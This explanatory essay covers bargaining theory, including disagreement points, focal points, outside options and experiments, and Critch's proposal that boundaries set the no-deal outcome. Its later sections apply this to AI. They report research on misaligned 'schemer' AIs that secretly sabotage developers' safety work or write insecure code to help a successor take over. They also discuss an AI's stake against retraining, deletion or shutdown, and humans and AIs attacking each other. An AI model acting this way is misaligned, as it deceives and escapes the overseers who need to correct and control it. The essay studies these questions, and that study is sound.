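# Boundaries as Disagreement Points and Focal Points in Bargaining

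## What are a disagreement point, a focal point and a boundary?

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating. A disagreement point is the set of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. A focal point is an option people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. A boundary is a physical or informational separation between an agent or living system and its surroundings, such as skin, a fence or a border. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed that boundaries help to settle what happens when negotiators fail to agree. His later essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) suggested that even civilizations with no contact might share a norm of respecting boundaries.

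### Payoffs without a zero

Game theorists describe a party's wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the party prefers. The numbers come from the party's choices between gambles. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined a Mr. Smith who can rank any two prospects, such as a sure Buick and a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. If Smith likes a sure Buick exactly as much as a 70 per cent chance of a Cadillac and a 30 per cent chance of no car, then on a scale where no car is 0 and a Cadillac is 1, a Buick is 0.7.

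Smith's choices determine only that spacing. The numbers 0, 7 and 10 describe them, and so do 100, 107 and 110. If u describes someone's preferences, then au + b describes them equally well for any b and any positive a. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit are both valid temperature scales, though they put zero at different temperatures.

Critch points out that nobody can tell which outcome is worth zero to an agent by examining the agent. This matters in bargaining because people speak of gains and losses, which have to be measured from some starting point. Nash gave the value zero to the outcome in which the two bargainers do not cooperate.

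### Too many equilibria

Game theorists usually predict what parties will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Often a game has far too many equilibria for this to be useful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses the prisoners' dilemma to illustrate the problem. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

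If the same two players meet every day forever, each can respond to a defection by defecting from then on. A defector then gains 1 that day but loses 1 on every later day, so steady cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

The same threat can also sustain much less equal arrangements, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose both players cooperate on two days out of three, and on the third day the favoured player defects while the other cooperates. The favoured player averages about 2.33 a day and the exploited player about 1.33. If the exploited player rebelled, they would then get only 1 a day, so a patient player accepts the arrangement.

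The general result is the folk theorem, and Robert Aumann proved a precise version of it in 1959. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a proof a few lines long in which everyone keeps to the agreed pattern until one player deviates, and the others hold that player to the minimum from then on. They also showed that in two-player games the result still holds when carrying out the punishment must be in the punisher's own interest. Critch notes that the ability to make commitments produces similarly many equilibria, and concludes that this leaves little basis for predicting what players will do or advising them on what they should do.

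### Choosing one outcome

Bargaining theorists try to pick one of many possible outcomes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes that their answer can be read either as a forecast of what negotiators will settle on or as the advice of a good arbitrator.

The theory reduces a negotiation to two ingredients. One is the feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement. Its outer edge is the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The other is the disagreement point, written d. Kıbrıs stresses that an agreement needs everyone's assent, whereas any one party can bring about d by refusing. No party should therefore accept less than d gives it.

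The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, no worse than d for either party, that maximises

(x1 − d1)(x2 − d2)

where x1 and x2 are the two parties' payoffs from the deal. Nash proved that no other rule always lands on the Pareto frontier, treats parties in identical positions identically, gives the same answer whatever scale each party's utility is on, and keeps its choice when options it passed over disappear.

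The formula also picks the same point whatever zero and unit are used for each party's utility. Subtracting d cancels the arbitrary b, and the arbitrary a only multiplies the whole product by a constant, which doesn't change which point is best. Adding the two gains would work less well, because doubling one party's numbers could shift the answer in that party's favour.

For example, two neighbours, A and B, can earn 20 by working their land together. Working separately, A gets 6 and B gets 4. We assume that payoffs are transferable, meaning that one neighbour can hand money to the other and a unit is worth the same to both. The feasible agreements are all the ways of sharing up to 20, and the disagreement point is (6, 4). The surplus, which is what an agreement adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs, is 20 − 10 = 10.

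If A gets x out of the 20, then B gets 20 − x, and the product of their gains is (x − 6)(16 − x). It comes to 24 when x is 10, to 25 when x is 11, and to 24 again when x is 12. So A gets 11 and B gets 9, and each is 5 better off than alone. With transferable payoffs the Nash solution always splits the surplus equally, and A's share is

(20 + dA − dB)/2

where dA and dB are what each neighbour gets without a deal. Raise dA from 6 to 10 and A's share rises from 11 to 13. Lower dB from 4 to 0, leaving dA at 6, and A's share rises to 13 as well. A therefore profits as much from a fall in B's fallback as from an equal improvement in its own.

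Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) gives a similar example with a house. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so an equal split of the £20,000 surplus sets the price at £60,000. Suppose instead that a rising market might end their talks, and that Aruna would then gain £3,000 by selling to another buyer and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying another house. An equal split of the remaining £10,000 lowers the price to £58,000, because Mohan has the better fallback.

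Equal division depends on the parties being equally placed in other respects. In Muthoo's account, it holds when buyer and seller are equally impatient. If Mohan, the buyer, is desperate and Aruna, the seller, is very patient, Mohan might pay £69,000. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of Nash's rule for parties with unequal bargaining power.

Attitudes to risk can also change the result. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, a country joining the European Union bargains over the tariff it may keep on European goods. Under the Nash solution, it may keep half of the highest possible tariff if both sides are neutral about risk, but only a third if it is the more risk-averse side. So (11, 9) is the answer for neighbours who differ only in what they can earn alone.

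The formula takes d as given. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists three places it might come from:

- the amount each party can guarantee itself when the other does its worst;
- an equilibrium that circumstances make the natural one to expect;
- threats that the parties choose strategically.

For the neighbours these could differ a lot. The figures 6 and 4 apply when each can farm undisturbed. If each could trample the other's crops, the guaranteed amounts might be close to nothing.

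### Focal points and signals

The natural equilibrium in Narahari's list is a focal point, also called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, who set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives a familiar teaching example. You and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but not on a place or time, when every phone and internet connection in the city fails. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon.

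The Eiffel Tower does not have to be convenient or pleasant, as long as each of you expects the other to choose it. In another version of Critch's story, you have lost your own phone, and your friend may have sent details that you never received. The tower is then a less reliable choice, because you cannot be sure that your friend is guessing at all. In the citywide blackout, the situation is what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that you both know it, you both know that the other knows it, and so on.

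Schelling found in informal experiments that people often coordinate well without talking. He doubted that theory alone could show which option will stand out. In a passage quoted by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he compared the attempt to trying to prove by formal deduction that a joke is funny. If he was right, a claim that something is focal needs evidence about the people, or other agents, making the choice.

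Focal points can also settle matters on which interests conflict. The Academy describes two countries that dispute a piece of territory. If both mobilise their armies, war is likely, and if only one does, it takes the land unopposed. There are two equilibria in which exactly one country mobilises, and each country prefers the one in which it takes the land. Even a slight difference in what they stand to gain may lead both to expect the country with more at stake to mobilise. The other then does best to hold back, even if it thinks the result is unfair.

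Two drivers who meet at a crossroads face the same kind of game. In the version in *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017), a driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, they crash and lose 100 each. The drivers could settle into a habit where one always goes and the other always stops and gets 0. They could also choose independently at random. In that equilibrium, each stops 100 times out of 101, both average 0, and they crash about once in ten thousand meetings.

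A traffic light does better by showing green to one driver and red to the other, half the time each way, so that each averages one half. Neither driver gains by disobeying, because going on red would mean a crash with the driver who has green, and waiting on green would give up the payoff of 1 when the other driver will stop anyway. This is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which each party follows a shared signal and none gains by departing from it alone. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

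The parties need not all see the same thing. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) retells an example of Aumann's in which a device makes a random draw and tells each player only part of the result. The players average 5 each by acting on what they learn, compared with about 4.67 in their best ordinary Nash equilibrium.

A focal point still has a role in a correlated equilibrium. Drivers could just as well stop on green and go on red, provided that everyone did. The payoffs give them a reason to obey the light, but what each colour means depends on what drivers expect of one another.

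### Boundaries and consent

Critch uses "boundary" for something more definite than a rule or a custom. It is a layer of some kind that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively, and whose existence is not merely a matter of that system's opinion. Critch gives six examples:

- a cell membrane;
- a person's skin;
- a fence around a family's yard;
- a digital firewall around a local network;
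- a lasting separation between two social groups;
- a national border.

*Acausal normalcy* defines a boundary more abstractly, as an approximate causal separation of regions in a physical space or an abstract one such as cyberspace. The separation is approximate because membranes let nutrients through and borders have crossings.

Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. If an employee asks before hugging the boss, the boss's personal space is working as a boundary, and asking is the procedure for crossing it. A norm that visitors need your consent to enter your home also concerns a boundary, but a norm that you should copy each season's fashions does not. Critch applies the same idea to beliefs, saying that you owe true and helpful ideas to someone who opens their mind to your influence.

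The test is easiest to apply to parties that can give or refuse consent, such as a person or, usually, a state acting through its government. It is less clear who would consent on behalf of a cell or of two estranged social groups. The test also does not depend on whether the line was drawn legitimately, so a fence separates two plots whether or not the person who built it had any right to the land.

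In 1950, Nash confined his analysis of bargaining to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This restriction comes close to assuming that both parties respect each other's boundaries, and it allows the disagreement point to stay fixed while they bargain.

A boundary could enter a negotiation between A and B in two ways. First, it might determine what happens without a deal. If talks fail, each neighbour goes back to its own side of the fence, and they earn 6 and 4. The fence then affects the bargain, although the bargain itself is about how to share the 20. Critch's proposal about disagreement points concerns this role.

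The boundary might instead be the deal that everyone expects. Suppose A and B both want an unfenced meadow between their plots, an old ditch runs across it, and almost any division would be better than a feud. They may divide the meadow at the ditch because each expects the other to expect it, just as the two friends in Paris go to the Eiffel Tower. The same line can be both a focal point and a disagreement point if the neighbours also fall back on it whenever later talks fail.

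Different facts would undermine the two roles. The fence no longer secures B's 4 if A can cross it and ruin B's crop once talks break down, even if it is obvious to both where the fence runs. The ditch stops being a focal point if another division, such as an equal number of acres each, is just as obvious, even if neither neighbour would ever harm the other.

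## Why might respect for boundaries be what happens when no deal is made?

In the farming example, A and B had fallbacks of 6 and 4, which stayed the same however the talks went. Critch argues that real fallbacks stay constant only when something protects them, and that boundaries can do this.

### A place to walk away to

The Nash solution and a well-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both require a constant disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Negotiators often call a party's outcome at the disagreement point its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA.

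Outside the theory, what a party gets if talks fail can depend on how it behaved during them. Critch gives the example of a business negotiation in which the other side makes an unacceptable threat. If the talks had failed in the ordinary way, you would have gone home and minded your own business. After the threat, you might go to the police and have the person arrested, which would change their no-deal payoff because of what they did during the talks. Nash took up this difficulty in his 1953 work on threats.

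Suppose that A gets 6 if polite talks fail. If A threatens to burn B's barn, B will report it, and the fine will reduce A's fallback to 2. An equal split of the surplus gives A 11 from the first fallback and 9 from the second. A's share therefore depends on how A will behave, which the formula has no term for.

A constant fallback therefore needs protection from whatever happens in the talks. For many people, Critch says, their home provides that protection. Norms against threatening people or interfering in what they do at home also make bargaining elsewhere simpler, because everyone knows that if the talks fail, each party will go home and do its own thing. The disagreement point is whatever they can achieve there.

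The police example shows that this protection is conditional. An arrest crosses the threatener's boundaries without consent, so home is a safe fallback only for people who have followed the rules themselves. The default has to include a rule about who may respond to a violation and how. People who all accept that rule can still disagree about who crossed a line first, and therefore about what the disagreement point is.

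Critch mentions one method that doesn't need a constant disagreement point, the "coco" (cooperative/competitive) solution of Kalai and Kalai, but it requires transferable payoffs. In the comments, John Wentworth replied that money meets this requirement if the sums are small enough that each extra unit matters about equally. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the sums are too large in the games that matter most, such as when superintelligent systems decide what to do with the resources of the universe.

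### Three tests for a protected fallback

Critch calls the account so far an uncontroversial overview of established research. The next step, using boundaries to select the disagreement point, carries the label "research ideas", and Critch offers no theorem or experiment in support of it. It consists of three questions, and one moves to the next only if the answer is no:

1. Is there already a physical boundary separating each agent from the other or from its environment, and is it strong?
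2. Is there a social convention that protects the boundary?
3. Would the agents have decided behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries?

A strong physical barrier lets each party disengage and use the resources inside its own boundary. The barrier's strength depends on the other party's tools, since a fence that stops B's sheep will not stop B's tractor. Each party also needs enough inside to live on, and B could threaten A's supply without touching A's wall by damming the stream that runs under it. Finally, both parties need protection, and a castle secures its owner's fallback but not that of the farmers in the fields below.

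A convention can protect a boundary that is easy to cross, such as a fence anyone could climb, but both parties have to recognise it, and it has to survive the failure of the talks, when at least one of them may be angry. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a post that builds on Critch's work, describes how people might maintain such a convention. In poker, "angle shooting" means deceiving other players to gain information, for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. If the rest of the table tolerates this, an honest player can leave for a table that doesn't. The post predicts that honest tables will win out this way, as cooperative groups can in a repeated prisoners' dilemma.

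This only works if players can recognize the trick and have other players to deal with instead. Two states that share a border, for example, cannot move away from each other. The author also relies on an analogy with repeated games, but the folk theorem shows that repetition can sustain exploitative arrangements as well as respectful ones.

In the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment best known from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Suppose one of two neighbours will be strong and the other weak, and each has an even chance of being either. If the strong one raids, it gets 8 and the weak one gets 0. If both respect the fence, the strong one gets 6 and the weak one gets 4. Before they know which they will be, each can expect an average of 4 with raiding and 5 without it, so both would choose to respect the fence. Critch suggests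 that agents who would have chosen this might already have agreed to it "acausally", by reasoning about each other without communicating.

However, once the strong neighbour learns of its strength, it can get 8 rather than 6 by ignoring an agreement that nobody actually made. The third test therefore works only if agents keep to what they would have agreed to and prefer boundaries to other rules. If the neighbours agreed to pool their harvests and take 5 each, they would do as well on average as by respecting the fence, without the risk. Cautious neighbours would choose pooling, unless they expected it to make them work less hard.

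### What the argument assumes

Critch looks for a fallback by first asking what protections already exist. This makes the argument look circular, because boundaries determine what happens without a deal only if the parties already respect or defend them, and we wanted to know whether they will.

The explanation isn't circular when the barrier is physically strong, because anyone can inspect it before the talks begin. But then the idea of a boundary adds little. If neither neighbour can get through the fence, 6 and 4 are what each can guarantee itself whatever the other does, and game theorists could already calculate that. The idea gives a new answer only when a party could cross the boundary but doesn't. Saying that people respect fences by convention doesn't explain why the convention exists. The veil of ignorance might explain it, but only for agents who honour hypothetical agreements.

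The argument explains why a safe home matters to a negotiation about something else, and what an analyst should look for before applying Nash's formula. It also gives people who want predictable bargaining a reason to maintain the protections. Critch adds that wars consist almost entirely of actual or threatened violations of existing boundaries and disputes over where new ones will be. This shows how much borders matter to states, but it is also evidence that states do not always respect them when talks fail.

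Biology offers some independent evidence that boundaries exist before anyone bargains over them. Critch had written that most formal descriptions of living rational agents leave out the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the post, partly disagreed, citing the many papers of Karl Friston and colleagues and the field of autopoiesis, which studies how living systems produce and maintain themselves. Critch accepted the references but replied that such ideas had not adequately reached economics and game theory, the post's subjects. The biological work helps show that boundaries are not arbitrary, but knowing how a cell maintains its membrane is not enough to predict whether a stranger will respect it.

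If the boundary is weak, B cannot secure its 4 just by refusing a deal, because A also has to hold back. Leaving each other alone is then itself a kind of agreement, which the two fall back on if they make no deal.

### When the fallback is another bargain

Vladimir Nesov similarly suggested, in a comment on Critch's post, that if a bargain cannot go ahead without violating someone's boundaries, the encounter escalates from trade towards conflict. The parties can then consider another bargain, within tighter and less comfortable boundaries, and if that fails they escalate again. For example, two countries that cannot agree on trade might close their border. If one later sends troops across it, they might still spare each other's cities.

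Nesov thought the sequence might continue until the parties can no longer judge how good or bad an outcome is. On this view, the destruction of one party stops the sequence before its final stage.

The comment contains no model, but the example of the neighbours shows why the number of stages might matter less than it seems. Suppose that a feud would leave A with 4 and B with 0, while leaving each other's crops alone would give them 10 in total. If they split the gain of 6 equally, A gets 7 and B gets 3. B in effect gives A 1 to stay off the crops. If they then bargain over working together, with 7 and 3 as their fallbacks, A gets 12 of the 20.

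A would also have got 12 by bargaining directly from the feud, because each equal split of the gains preserves the gap of 4 between them. So if both neighbours look ahead to the feud, the fence does not change the final terms. The fence matters only if A treats staying off B's crops as settled and asks for nothing in return.

### Which side of the line is the AI on?

Critch's post is the first in the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which is meant to lead from this gap in game theory to AI alignment and existential risk. Critch ends the post by suggesting that whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on certain boundaries, including those of the human body, the human mind, territory, and cyberspace.

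For people, "each keeps to its own side" would mean that AI systems do not harm their bodies or enter their homes and private devices without permission. AI systems would also leave power grids, water supplies and farms under human control, and would not subvert the courts, governments and other institutions through which people decide things together. Critch counts the mind as having a boundary, so manipulation could be a violation too.

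An AI's own side of the boundary is harder to identify. One candidate is its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. Developers would cross that boundary by retraining or deleting the AI without its consent. Other candidates are the computing power it uses and its continued operation. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) suggests that an AI might also want things such as control over all future copies of itself, or a promise that nobody will run copies of it on certain inputs, but says it is unclear what AIs will want.

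It isn't clear who the party is. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) distinguishes a set of weights from an instance, which is one running copy, and notes that instances may or may not care what happens to each other. A developer who switches off an instance crosses a boundary drawn around that instance, but not one drawn around the weights.

Ownership makes this worse. When an AI runs on a company's hardware, everything that might count as the AI's side of a boundary is inside the company's side. Deleting the AI crosses no boundary if boundaries follow property, but it is about as serious a crossing as there could be if they follow the separation between a system and its surroundings. A host faces a milder version of this problem with a guest, whose skin is still a boundary inside the host's house, but the host can end the visit and the guest can go home. An AI with no other hardware to run on can't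 leave, so removing it from the company's hardware means shutting it down.

Critch's tests do not resolve whether control over an AI belongs to the AI or its owner. A data centre's locks and passwords protect the company's control over the AI, not the AI's control over itself. The answer behind a veil of ignorance may depend on whether the people choosing the rules must consider that they could turn out to be an AI. The remaining test is convention, and present law favours the owner.

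### What no deal would consist of

Under the legal default that Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI system is property, and its owner may copy, modify, limit or destroy it. If the AI resisted, the government would almost certainly take the owner's side. They model the result as a game between humans and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human goals. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it totally. An AI attack is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals.

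If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium.

In this model, mutual ignoring comes closest to each side staying within its own boundaries. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs and accept that other games could describe the situation, so the model does not prove that mutual ignoring would fail. If attacking a peaceful opponent had a payoff below 3,000, mutual ignoring would also be an equilibrium, and each side would need some reason to expect the other to choose it. The model also covers only AI systems of very roughly human ability, for which a fight would be risky.

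A weaker AI would have different alternatives. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that secretly acts against its developers but has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Without a deal, it can expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. It might write insecure software or do poor safety research to help a successor take over, hoping that the successor will share its goals or reward it. The developers might be able to make a deal with a different AI instead. If they make no deal with this one, it secretly sabotages their work and they try to detect the sabotage.

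Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model in which the alternative to agreement is war. People could also lose a great deal without one. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates what people had before AI from what they would have if bargaining with it failed. The no-deal payoff for humans is

(1 − δ)b

where b is their payoff before AI and δ is the fraction of it that they would lose. If b is 100 and δ is 0.3, people would get 70 without a deal. They would therefore do better to accept an agreement worth 80, although it leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

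Mohseni notes that δ can be above zero just because an AI outbids people for land, energy and materials. The sellers would have consented, so people could become poorer without anyone crossing a boundary. Those who rent their homes and buy their food would be especially exposed, because they have so little inside their own boundaries. Mohseni accepts that δ would be zero if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything people have. This leaves open whether a much stronger AI would have any reason to hold back.

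### Giving an AI something to fall back on

The most direct way to give an AI a boundary would be a legal right not to be switched off, deleted or given new goals. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such rights would be enough to keep the peace. Every gain to the AI from such a right is a loss to humans, so a promise to respect it would not be very credible. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs, so that continued trade is worth more to both sides than an attack.

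Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest a more limited form of protection. They argue that even if American law recognised some future AI systems as persons, it would almost always permit a reversible suspension that stores their weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Storage could therefore be an AI's fallback when talks fail.

How much an AI values being stored depends on what it wants. When a reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* proposed keeping a copy of every AI and running it from time to time, another replied that an AI cannot fetch the coffee if it is "preserved in a vault". For an AI that cares only about finishing a task, storage may be no better than deletion.

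Other proposals would improve the AI's position without setting a boundary around it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends that developers consider giving an AI the inexpensive things it wants unless they catch it behaving dangerously. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* recommends offering AIs alternatives to working for humans, and advises against threatening them into good behaviour. It also considers rewarding an AI that helps without a prior agreement by giving it enough that it does not regret helping. An aggressive AI would then receive more than one with scruples about harming people, because the scrupulous AI needs less to be content. Giving each AI a share of the value it adds would avoid this, but according to the essay, it is very unclear what baseline to measure that value from.

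*Risk-Averse AIs* shows that how much humans must offer an AI to make a deal depends heavily on its attitude to risk. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. A strongly risk-averse AI would accept about $394, even if it saw only a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay. Redwood Research proposes paying a foundation that represents the AI's interests, because an AI cannot enforce a contract in its own name.

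Any such negotiation would affect the AI's fallback, because the AI may have to reveal that it is misaligned to make a deal, and the developers can use this against it if the talks fail. By default, the AI will not remember the conversation. The developers could promise in advance how they will treat what they learn, but Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, explains why an AI might not believe them. The company controls the AI's training data, the results its software tools return and everything it reads while running, so the company could fake the foundation's website or a signed contract. Potham proposes remedies such as escrow, in which payment sits outside the company's control, but says it is unclear how well they would resist tampering.

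## Does having a safe home get you a better deal?

Critch treats the disagreement point as each party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and Sebenius's *BATNAs in Negotiation* likewise traces the concept to game theory. Bargaining theorists distinguish two kinds of alternative. An inside option is a benefit a party enjoys while the talks continue, and an outside option is one it can get only by ending them. A home can be either, and which one it is affects its value in a negotiation.

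### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's formula leaves out how people bargain. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, supplied a procedure. Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next offer. They can take turns forever.

Delay is costly, which gives them a reason to settle. Suppose that each round of delay takes a tenth off the value of any share. Let x be what a player gets when it is that player's turn to propose. The other player could reject the offer, wait a round and become the proposer, and today that prospect is worth 0.9x. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x, has no reason to offer more, and keeps the rest:

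x = 1 − 0.9x

So x is about 0.526, the other player gets about 0.474, and they agree at once. The proposer has an advantage because the other player would have to wait to make a counteroffer, and this advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter. Two equally patient players then share the pie equally, as they would under the Nash solution.

A player's share in this model depends heavily on patience. When rounds are very short, a player who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year gets two-thirds of the pie when bargaining with one who discounts it at 10 per cent, according to a formula in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). If each round instead costs each player a fixed sum, Rubinstein proved that a first proposer with even a slightly lower cost than the other player takes everything.

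The reasoning assumes that players ignore empty threats. You can announce that your offer is final, but if I reject it, you will still prefer hearing my counteroffer to having no deal. Game theorists call an equilibrium "subgame-perfect" if players would want to carry out every threat it contains. With three players taking turns, this requirement no longer narrows down the possible divisions. In an example by Avner Shaked, any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are reasonably patient.

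### Living off the land while you talk

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky connected this procedure to Nash's formula in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). They studied two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that talks will break down. In both cases the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the disagreement point differs. According to a 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement point is what the parties would receive during an endless impasse if they settle because they are impatient, and what they would receive after a breakdown if they settle because talks might break down.

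In Muthoo's example of a house sale, a rising market might have ended the talks against both parties' wishes, so what each could gain elsewhere counted in full when setting the price.

Under the outside option principle, however, an option to leave affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would otherwise get by staying. If it is, the party gets a deal worth exactly as much as leaving, and the other party keeps the rest.

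Suppose the neighbours' figures are yearly, so A and B earn 20 a year together, or 6 and 4 apart. If both keep farming while they talk, they lose only the extra 10 from cooperating for each year of delay. They are in effect bargaining over that 10, and each gets half of it on top of what its own land yields, so A gets 11 and B gets 9.

Now suppose neither can sow anything while they negotiate, but either can leave the talks for good and farm alone. They forgo the full 20 until they agree, and two equally patient neighbours will take 10 each. A could get 6 by leaving and B could get 4, but both would rather have 10, so A gains nothing from having the better land.

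If A's exit were worth 13, perhaps because of a job in town, B would have to offer A 13 to keep it from leaving. B would not have to offer more, because A would have no reason to leave if it could get 13 by staying. A would therefore get 13 and B would get 7. Treating the 13 as A's disagreement payoff would instead give A 14.5.

An extra pound of yearly income during the talks therefore adds 50 pence to A's share of the final deal, whatever A starts with. An extra pound on the value of A's exit adds nothing until the exit is worth more than 10, and a full pound after that. If A has both kinds of option, the exit helps only if it is worth more than the share A would get with the inside option alone. When both neighbours farm during the talks, for example, A can already expect 11, so an exit worth 10.5 would not help.

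### Houses, topsoil and coal

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, complains that legal scholars often confuse the two kinds of option. His simplest example is a woman selling a house. She can live in it while she bargains, so living there is an inside option, and it makes her less anxious to sell. An offer from a second buyer is an outside option, because she must end her talks with the first buyer to accept it.

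The same distinction applies to threats, depending on whether a party can carry one out and still have something to bargain over. In an example that Wickelgren adapts from a court case, a miner has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both would gain if the miner paid the farmer to cancel it. Splitting the $22,000 saving equally would give the farmer $19,000. But if the farmer insists on the work, there is nothing left to cancel once the soil is back, so the miner can offer $8,000 and wait. Doing the work in stages would not change this, as long as there is a last stage.

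A contract for monthly coal deliveries works differently. Suppose each delivery costs the supplier 10 more than the contract price and benefits the buyer by 2. The deliveries are reversible because they can continue while the parties discuss ending the contract. If each month's delay takes a tenth off the value of money, all future deliveries would cost the supplier 100 and be worth 20 to the buyer. If the parties split the gain from ending the contract equally, the supplier pays the buyer 60. The supplier could instead break the contract and pay damages of 80, but this outside option is worse than paying 60, so it doesn't affect the deal.

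### What a boundary has to shelter

Critch proposes going home as the disagreement point. Whether this works depends on whether people can also live and work at home while they negotiate. Being able to do so gets them better terms because they can take their time. If they can go home only by giving up the deal, having a home guarantees that they will do no worse than going there, but otherwise has no effect.

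For wage talks during a strike, Binmore and colleagues set the disagreement point at what each side receives while the strike lasts. Strikers who own their homes and grow some of their food can hold out more comfortably, which should raise the wage they settle for. A job offer in another city won't raise it further unless the job pays more than that wage.

Critch's three tests for a protected fallback cover what secures the boundary, but they don't cover whether a party can live behind it and still return to negotiations. A household with one month's savings may be safe at home, but it can't afford to stay there bargaining for a year.

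Even a home that offers only an exit can help a weak bargainer. If A were so impatient that it would otherwise settle for 3 of the 20, an exit worth 6 would double its share. A safe home would then protect A from a very bad deal, though it wouldn't give A half of the surplus.

### How people respond in experiments

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle against the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs. The subjects were London School of Economics students who had not studied bargaining theory. Wickelgren reports that the principle predicted the results much better than splitting the difference did.

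This is good evidence against the common practice, but weaker evidence that people reason as Rubinstein's players do. If neither party has a good exit and both are equally patient, the principle leads to roughly equal shares, which people might choose anyway because they seem fair or obvious.

Equal shares are attractive to bargainers. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Each participant first earned a disagreement payoff by converting strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string. In some pairs, both people made a single demand at the same time, and received their disagreement payoffs if the demands totalled more than £10. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange proposals.

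Under the Nash solution, an extra pound on your own disagreement payoff should bring you 50 pence, and an extra pound on your opponent's should cost you 50 pence. Anbarci and Feltovich added the sizes of the two effects and compared the sum with the predicted total of one pound.

| | One demand each | Two minutes of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Response, neither fallback above £5 | 27% of prediction | 67% |
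| Response, one fallback above £5 | 70% | 82% |
| Equal splits among agreements, neither fallback above £5 | 54% | 42% |
| Equal splits among agreements, one fallback above £5 | 5% | 8% |

Participants came close to the full response only when they could exchange proposals and an equal split would have left one of them worse off than no deal. If the neighbours responded at the 67 per cent rate, A, with its better land, would get about 10.67 rather than 11.

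Anbarci and Feltovich also review earlier experiments, most of which found a similar shortfall. In their own 2013 study, people showed about 40 per cent of the predicted response with single demands and 60 per cent with free proposals. Fischer and colleagues found about three-quarters in 2007, and Kahn and Murnighan found between 48 and 88 per cent in 1993, depending on the measure. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, many pairs split the money equally even though one person could have had about 80 per cent of it without an agreement. Those pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the deal together, which may have made it embarrassing to ask for more.

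The Aberdeen participants received their disagreement payoffs only after the talks ended, either at the deadline or when one of them pressed a button to stop. One could therefore see these payoffs as outside options, which should have had no effect unless one was above £5. That prediction fits the collapse in equal splits above £5, but not the 67 per cent response below it. Participants also lost nothing by waiting before the deadline, so Rubinstein's model does not strictly apply. They seem to have given a modest fallback some weight, though less than Nash's formula requires.

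### When the rule for exits fails

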